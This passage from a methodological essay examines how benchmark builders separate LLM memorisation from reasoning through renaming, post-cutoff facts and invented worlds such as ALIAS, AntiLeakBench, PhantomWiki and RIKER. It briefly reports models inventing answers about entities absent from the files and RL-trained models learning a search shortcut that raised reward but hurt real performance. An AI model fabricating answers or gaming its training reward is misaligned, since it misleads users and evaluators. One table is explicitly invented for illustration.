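To separate M from C, an evaluator needs to know how renaming affects results when the model has no memory of the material. Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) created this condition for a programming task in *ALIAS*. A model reads a description of a computer system and writes a specification in TLA+, a formal language whose specifications a program can check. They gave every identifier in 111 tasks a random new name and used the checker to confirm that the renamed reference solutions still worked.

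After renaming, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 28.3 to 18.2 percent. Most of the drop came from the grader, although many studies would attribute it to memorisation. In 78 of the tasks, the grader required names that the description never mentioned. One task required a property called `TypeOK`, a common convention that a model might guess, but renaming changed it to `Octvcq`, which no model could guess. Bisharat and colleagues also graded what the specifications did, regardless of names, on the 90 tasks where this was possible. With this grading, renaming lowered Opus 4.8's score from 38.4 to 35.3 percent and left GPT-5's at 10.9.

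They then trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, each on a different half of the tasks. Every task was familiar to one copy and new to the other, so they could calculate

M = (O − R) on familiar tasks − (O − R) on new tasks

Renaming lowered scores by 4.9 points on new tasks, where memory could not have helped, and by 8.2 points on familiar ones. Memory therefore accounts for 3.3 points, about 40% of the drop on familiar tasks, though the margin of error includes zero. With Gemma 4 31B, renaming lowered scores on new tasks by only 1.3 points, and memory accounted for 3.6 points of the drop on familiar ones. Because the drop on new tasks varies by model, evaluators cannot measure it on one model and subtract it from another's result.

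Renaming also removed only part of the advantage from memory. The Qwen copy that had trained on the original tasks beat the other copy by 7.6 points on those tasks and by 4.2 points on the renamed ones. It may have remembered the structure of the solutions, which renaming does not change. R can therefore overstate reasoning even while O − R overstates memory.

The training in this experiment resembles item leakage more than source exposure, because the models trained on each description with its solution three times. Copies trained on the solution files alone showed no measurable gain in correctness.

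### Controls for a renaming study

Bisharat and colleagues could use a checker to confirm that their renamed tasks still worked, but people or other models have to check ordinary text. For *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026), a benchmark about mock politeness in dialogue, a program confirmed that each replacement was reversible, and two language models looked for changes in meaning. The researchers dropped 17 of 525 questions because they depended on the names or had unresolved problems. They tested five models with two sets of new names. Four lost between 3.5 and 9.7 points on average, and the fifth kept its score with both sets.

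Evaluators can check whether a result depends on the choice of names by repeating the test with a second set. The choice mattered in Hospital, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.50 with one naming style and 0.16 with the other. The new names should keep different people distinguishable, and a grader should not require a name that the task never gives.

Other clues can reveal who is behind a new name. *SynthWorlds* (2025), which renames a whole section of Wikidata, also shifts the dates for this reason. AnonyRAG's main task is a poor test of retrieval, but it would be a good way to check whether a model can still identify renamed characters. A model that can tell that `PERSON#200` is Queequeg may still be able to use what it remembers of *Moby-Dick*.

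The most important control is to rename material that the model does not know. Evaluators who can't train a model could use closed-book runs to find unfamiliar items of similar difficulty, then subtract the score drop that renaming causes on those items from the drop on familiar ones. For the Skype test, they could build a private database with the same structure as Wikidata. Each prompt would use separate prefixes for things and relations and state the direction of every link. If masking lowered scores as much on the private database as on Wikidata, memory of Wikidata would not be the cause.

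## Do new facts or invented worlds remove the advantage?

Renaming hides facts that a model may already know. Benchmark builders can also choose facts that the model could not have learned because they are too recent or invented. Using recent facts prevents most recall, but the model may have learned an outdated answer that interferes, and some recent facts are easy to guess. Invented facts have no outdated version, but the text that states them is usually artificial and repetitive, and a model can be trained on it.

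### From a Wikidata edit to a test question

AntiLeakBench, by Wu and colleagues, uses facts that changed after a model's knowledge cutoff. It finds them in Wikidata, which gives many facts start and end dates. A program groups the facts in a copy of the database by subject and relation, then sorts each group by start date. For Lionel Messi and "member of sports team", Paris Saint-Germain comes before Inter Miami. If the Inter Miami entry starts after the cutoff, the program treats it as new knowledge. It skips cases where the latest value matches the old one, such as a player who has returned to his previous club.

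The program then searches the revision history of Messi's Wikipedia article for a version saved after the start date. It keeps that version only if the summary mentions both Messi and Inter Miami. A template supplies the question, "What sports team is Lionel Andrés Messi a member of?", and the answer key lists Inter Miami and its other names. The model receives the article alone or with three, five or seven unrelated ones. For a multi-hop question, the program adds a second triple and its article, and the question becomes who coaches Messi's team (Gerardo Martino at the time).

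Nobody has to write or label anything, so an evaluator can rerun the program on a newer copy of Wikidata whenever new models appear. Three graduate students checked 200 of the questions and judged about 97 percent of the answers correct.

### What the drop after the cutoff measures

Wu and colleagues tested twelve models released in 2023 and 2024 on questions about changes from before and after the models' cutoffs, always supplying the article. Most models did worse on the later changes. Vicuna-v1.5-7B's scores began to fall near its cutoff in September 2022, while GPT-4o-mini's held steady until its cutoff in October 2023 and then fell. Wu and colleagues conclude that memory had inflated the scores on earlier changes.

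That conclusion treats the whole drop as lost help, but part of it could be interference from an outdated answer. Suppose that a model with no memory of a fact would score *b* when it reads the article. Remembering the right answer adds *H* points, and remembering an outdated one takes away *I* points. Then

score before the cutoff = b + H

score after the cutoff = b − I

drop = H + I

Only *H* is inflation. If *H* were zero, the score would still drop, even though the earlier score had measured reading accurately.

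The multiple-choice version offers some evidence of interference. Over the test period, Mistral-Nemo's share of correct choices fell from 91.0 to 85.5 percent, while its share of outdated choices rose from 6.4 to 13.3 percent. The combined share of the other two options, "Unknown" and an answer to an unrelated question, must therefore have fallen from 2.6 to 1.2 percent. Only the outdated option gained share, as we would expect if the model remembered outdated facts, such as that Messi plays in Paris.

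This evidence is not conclusive, because the outdated team was also the only plausible wrong option. In the published example, the unrelated option for Messi's team is "Prime Minister of Romania". A model that had never heard of Messi but misread his article would probably choose Paris Saint-Germain too, since the article discusses his time there. Adding another football club from the article, such as Barcelona, would help distinguish misreading from outdated memory.

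Chance could also explain much of the drop. The 819 single-fact questions for the later period cover five three-month intervals, or about 164 questions each. If Mistral-Nemo's two figures each come from a single interval of that size, the margin of error on the difference is about 7 points, more than the 5.5-point fall in correct answers. Similar falls in other models add less support than they seem to, because all the models in a group answered the same questions, and an interval with harder questions would lower all their scores. Four of the five models in the older group are also versions of Llama 2, so they learned from the same pretraining text.

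A fairer comparison would use the same questions across models with different cutoffs. If scores on questions about changes from early 2024 fall only for models whose training data ended in 2023, memory is the likely cause. If they also fall for a model with a cutoff in June 2024, the questions are probably harder. Wu and colleagues found that some models' scores declined before their cutoffs. They suggest that training data contains little about the last few months before a cutoff because people take time to write about events. That is plausible, but harder questions could produce the same decline.

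### When a new fact is not new

AntiLeakBench assumes that nobody could have known a fact before its start date, but many changes are public earlier. Messi announced in June 2023 that he would join Inter Miami and signed in July. Alexander Stubb won Finland's presidential election in February 2024 and took office in March. A model whose training data ended after such news but before the start date could know a fact that AntiLeakBench counts as new.

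Some facts dated after the training cutoff are familiar to the model because they were announced early, and some dated shortly before it are unfamiliar because the training data contains little text from that period. Both effects make the questions from before and after the cutoff more alike, so comparing them would tend to underestimate the effect of memory. Evaluators could leave out facts from the months on either side of the cutoff.

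Multi-hop questions have another weakness, because a new first fact can lead to an old or obvious answer. One AntiLeakBench question asks who is married to the president of Finland. Stubb became president in 2024, but his marriage is much older, so a model that guesses he is president can name his wife from its training data. Another asks for the citizenship of the head coach of Marquez Valdes-Scantling's team. Valdes-Scantling had moved from the Green Bay Packers to the Kansas City Chiefs, both American football teams with American coaches. A model can answer correctly if it still places him in Green Bay or guesses from the sport.

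Closed-book runs would catch such questions, but AntiLeakBench does not include any. Its only evidence that models lack the new facts is that the facts are more recent than the models' training cutoffs. A published set of questions therefore stays "contamination-free" only for models with cutoffs earlier than the facts it tests. Messi's 2023 transfer, for example, happened before the cutoff of any current model.

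### New papers with guessable answers

HybridRAG-Bench includes closed-book runs. Lin and colleagues collected recent arXiv papers on reinforcement learning, governance and bioinformatics. A language model extracted methods, datasets, policies and other items from each set of papers and linked them in a knowledge graph. A program picked paths through the graph, and a language model turned each path and the passages behind it into a question and answer. An automated check then removed questions that could not be answered from the evidence, as well as those with phrases such as "in this paper". This left 863 to 1,040 questions per subject.

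The overall closed-book scores of 23 to 44 percent conceal large differences between types of question. These are the scores for Qwen2.5-72B when it reasoned step by step:

| Type of question | Reinforcement learning | Governance | Bioinformatics |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | 25.2 | 27.5 | 32.2 |
| One fact with a condition | 29.4 | 27.3 | 35.3 |
| Several facts | 25.9 | 24.8 | 18.1 |
| Several facts, difficult | 23.8 | 21.0 | 22.6 |
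| Counterfactual | 87.0 | 91.9 | 83.4 |
| Open-ended | 50.6 | 40.7 | 57.3 |

If Qwen had read the papers, it should have done well on single-fact questions, which mostly need recall. It did far better on counterfactual questions, where general knowledge of the field may be enough. For example, if a question asks how an agent would have performed without one part of its training method, "It would probably have learned more slowly" is a sensible reply. Lin and colleagues also had the question-writing model give cautious reference answers, so a cautious guess has a good chance of matching. Even Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, got 50 to 55 percent of the counterfactual questions right with step-by-step reasoning. Like Qwen, it did worse when given documents, scoring only 1.7 to 3.5 percent with ordinary text retrieval.

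A score of about 25 percent on single facts is harder to explain. Some answers may be common enough to guess. For a question about which algorithm a new robot-control method builds on, a model could name the most popular one and often be right. The papers may also restate older facts that were in the model's training data.

The models' training cutoffs give some evidence that exposure to the papers was not the main cause. Lin and colleagues list a cutoff of July 2024 for DeepSeek V3.2, December 2023 for Llama 3.3 70B and October 2023 for Qwen2.5-72B. With step-by-step reasoning, the three models' overall closed-book scores on HybridRAG-Bench were within about 4 points of each other on every subject, even though DeepSeek is also nearly ten times larger than the other two. By contrast, on the film and sports questions that Lin and colleagues used to compare Qwen models, accuracy rose steeply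 with newer cutoffs. The similar scores on HybridRAG-Bench are more consistent with shared general knowledge than with memory of particular recent papers.

Evaluators could test this by replacing the named method in each question with an invented one and keeping the answer key. Any closed-book answers that were still correct would have to be guesses from the rest of the question. The share of correct answers would give *c*, the success rate of guessing used in the earlier correction for closed-book scores. Open questions have no fixed number of options from which to calculate *c*.

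### New questions about old facts

Benchmark builders sometimes try to make a fresh test by writing new questions from an existing source. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this with a program called KGQAGen in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*. Their main concern was wrong answer keys. They checked over 1,000 questions from 16 benchmarks and found that only 57 percent were sound on average. The figure for WebQSP was 52 percent. One WebQSP question asks who is president of Peru "now", and the listed answer is Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016.

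KGQAGen starts from a subject on Wikipedia's list of vital articles and collects related Wikidata triples until GPT-4.1 judges that they support a question with at least two steps. GPT-4.1 then writes the question, the answer and a database query. KGQAGen runs the query on Wikidata and discards the question if the result still differs from GPT-4.1's answer after three attempts to repair the query. Of 15,451 questions, 10,787 passed. People checked 300 of these and found 96 percent correct.

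The new questions covered existing facts. Without access to Wikidata, GPT-4.1 answered 57.0 percent of the test questions correctly when a language model graded the answers and could accept different wording. The list of vital articles favours famous subjects, which are easier to recall. New questions guard against item leakage but not against source exposure. Similarly, models still recognised the films in CoRE even though the film records were fresh.

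The researchers also supplied the exact triples behind each question. The last column below shows *r* from the earlier formula, *r* = (*S* − *k*)/(1 − *k*), with the question-only score as *k*.

| Model | Question only | With the triples | Estimated success on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.2 | 84.9 | 67.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 12.3 | 73.8 | 70.1 |

GPT-4o leads Llama 2 by 11 points when both models have the triples, but the lead disappears on the questions GPT-4o could not already answer. This doesn't prove that Llama 2 reads triples as well as GPT-4o, because the questions GPT-4o could not answer from memory are probably harder than average, and a larger share of them are faulty. Still, the comparison illustrates how much a ranking can depend on old facts even when every question is new.

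### A world generated by rules

Invented worlds remove the source altogether. *PhantomWiki* (Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that creates a population of fictional people and a small encyclopedia about them. It builds family trees by adding parents and children one at a time, then makes each pair of people friends with a fixed probability. It gives everyone a name, a job, a hobby and a date of birth that fits the family tree. Templates turn these facts into articles of about 160 tokens, with sentences such as "The hobby of David is birdwatching."

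A grammar, or set of rules for building sentences, produces the questions. One rule turns "the ⟨relation⟩ of ⟨name⟩" into "the friend of David", and applying it again gives "the nephew of the friend of David". Each question has a matching query in Prolog, a logic programming language, which finds every correct answer from the stored facts. The articles list only close relatives, so finding a nephew takes two steps (a sibling, then the sibling's son) and finding a second cousin takes five.

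Memorising one of these worlds would not help with another. Fifty people form 1,225 possible pairs of friends, which allows 2¹²²⁵ possible friendship networks. Gong and colleagues made new worlds for their tests and asked 500 questions about each. The scores below are F1 scores for the model's list of answers. The models reasoned step by step, with either every article in the prompt or a search tool.

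| Model | 50 people, all articles | 500 people, all articles | 500 people, search | 5,000 people, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7 | 41.0 | 37.4 | 36.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48.4 | 26.0 | 35.6 | 30.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 34.6 | 25.2 | 27.0 | 23.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 52.4 | 19.7 | 3.6 | 4.7 |

All the models answered the easiest questions in the smallest world almost perfectly, so they could read the odd prose. Their scores fell as questions required more steps, approaching zero at about 15. When a conventional retriever chose four articles before the model began, scores were near zero from five steps onwards. The retriever could find David's article but could not identify which friend's article to fetch next.

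Missing memories cannot explain these declines, since no model had memories of David at any number of steps. The declines reflect how well the models find and chain facts. The results also have limits unrelated to the fictional world. For instance, Gong and colleagues capped replies at 4,096 tokens, which may have cut off DeepSeek-R1-32B's long reasoning. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, and current ones may do much better.

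A low score on PhantomWiki also does not measure how much memory inflates scores on other benchmarks. GPT-4o might score higher on HotpotQA because it remembers Wikipedia, or because HotpotQA questions seldom require following long chains of relationships. To estimate how much memory helps, evaluators need real and invented versions of the same questions.

Models can also guess correctly, since a question like "How many brothers does David have?" has only a few likely answers. But in an invented world, a closed-book run measures only guessing, whereas with real facts the score can also include what the model already knew.

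### Invented leases and repeated templates

PhantomWiki's articles are dull because Gong and colleagues put accuracy first. They tried having Llama 3.3 70B write the articles but found factual errors, so they kept the templates. In *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, Roig (2025), who works at the company Kamiwaza AI, tried to produce more realistic documents without using a language model. Roig's benchmark, RIKER, imitates a company's files.

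The program fills a database with invented people, properties and contracts, then produces leases, sales reports and staff evaluations from it. Templates vary the tone, the order of sections and the optional clauses. The documents share one set of facts, so the agent who closes a lease can reappear in a sales report and a staff evaluation. Questions can therefore cover the rent in one lease or the total rent that a landlord collects across many, and the answers come from the database.

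| Model | One document, 32,000 tokens | One document, 200,000 tokens | Several documents, 32,000 tokens | Several documents, 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 91.4 | 88.8 | 92.6 | 59.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 85.2 | 83.5 | 95.5 | 55.5 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 90.2 | 80.5 | 85.5 | 52.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.6 | 75.5 | 87.5 | 46.9 |

The columns give the percentage of correct answers, and the token counts are the total length of the files. As in PhantomWiki, the models could usually find a single fact but did much worse when they had to combine facts from a large collection.

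RIKER also includes questions about people and companies that do not appear in the files. The right reply is that the answer is unknown, and any specific answer must be made up. In a larger run, DeepSeek-V3.1 found 95.1 percent of the facts in the files but made up an answer to 17.3 percent of the questions about absent ones. For GLM-4.5, the figures were 96.7 and 2.1 percent. With real people, an evaluator could not be sure whether the model had made up an unsupported answer or remembered it from training.

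Roig generated four separate collections with the same settings to test whether results depend on the particular names and documents. DeepSeek-V3.1 and GLM-4.5 varied by 1.5 points across them, and Granite-4-Small, the weakest of the four models tested, varied by 6.1. Roig takes this stability as evidence that the benchmark resists contamination. It is good evidence that the scores do not depend on one set of names, but it would not reveal a model that had practised on the generator, because that model would do equally well on all four collections. Roig does warn that a generator with too little variety offers "little to no protection". That warning also applies to PhantomWiki, which has an enormous number of possible worlds but used only 50 question templates.

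### Practising on the generator

Kabra, Selvam and colleagues (2026), in *PhantomEnvironments*, deliberately trained models on PhantomWiki to find out whether a fictional world can teach a model to search. Four small models practised on about 55,000 generated questions using reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards correct answers and training makes the behaviour behind them more likely. The trained models did about as well in a new world of the same size as in the one where they had practised, so they had learned something other than facts about particular people.

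Some of what the models learned also helped on other benchmarks. Qwen2.5-3B's F1 rose from 40.1 to 60.9 on HotpotQA and from 21.9 to 39.4 on MuSiQue, which share no people or templates with PhantomWiki. But the models learned a shortcut in one experiment, where the questions described people by several attributes, including rare ones. They pasted the whole question into the search box, because the rare attribute alone would bring up the right article. They stopped breaking questions into steps, and their performance on real benchmarks suffered.

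PhantomWiki scores are therefore hard to compare between a model that has practised on the generator and one that has not. The practised model may be better at searching in general, know the templates better, or both. Testing the models on a different generator would help distinguish these explanations, which a new random world from the same generator does not do.

Kabra and colleagues also used SynthWorlds, which has one set of questions with real names and a matching set with invented ones. SynthWorlds treats the difference between the two scores as the advantage from knowing real facts. The differences below come from the published F1 scores.

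| Model | Real − invented, before training | Real − invented, after training in fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 7.8 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.0 | −1.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Phi-4-mini | 7.0 | 8.4 |

Training Qwen2.5-3B instead on the same number of real Wikipedia questions widened the gap to about 11 points. Kabra and colleagues conclude that real training questions let a model rely on remembered facts, while fictional ones force it to search. The results for the two Qwen models fit this explanation well, but Llama's gap hardly changed and Phi's grew slightly, though each difference has a standard error of roughly 2 points.

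The Qwen result suggests that a small gap does not rule out exposure, because a model may have seen the source but rely little on its memory of it. Training in a fictional world should not have erased what the Qwen models had memorized about real people, so they probably still had those facts and had learned to look them up anyway.

### Combining new and invented facts

New facts and invented facts have different weaknesses, so an evaluator can learn more by using both in one test. The questions would have the same form throughout, and the model would answer them closed-book and with the right document. The new facts would fall into two groups. Some would replace an older answer, like Messi's team. Others would have no older answer, like the first director of a newly founded institute. The scores in this table are made up:

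| Kind of fact | Closed-book | With the document |
|---|---|---|
| Old and real | 50 | 85 |
| New, with no older answer | 12 | 80 |
| New, replacing an older answer | 6 | 74 |
| Invented | 10 | 79 |

When given the document, the model scores 5 points higher on old facts than on new facts that have no older answer. This difference is the help from memory, *H*. The model scores another 6 points lower on new facts that do have an older answer, and this drop is the interference, *I*. A test like AntiLeakBench would measure only the total drop of 11 points, and an evaluator who attributed all of it to inflated scores would report more than twice the true inflation of 5 points.

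The closed-book score of 10 on invented facts is the success rate of guessing. The score of 12 on new facts is barely higher, so there would be little reason to suspect that the model had seen them. When the model is given the document, its scores on new and invented facts differ by 1 point, which suggests that the invented text is about as easy to read as the real text. For a fair comparison, the evaluator should write the invented facts into ordinary Wikipedia articles, not into sentences like PhantomWiki's. Some questions should come from a second, private generator with different templates. A model that did unusually well only on the public generator's questions would probably have practised on that generator.

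New and invented facts may still differ in difficulty, so the evaluator should also test a model whose training cutoff falls after the new facts appeared. If this model's advantage over the earlier one is larger on the new facts than on the invented ones, exposure is the likely reason. The evaluator can reuse the original questions for this comparison, provided they have been kept private.
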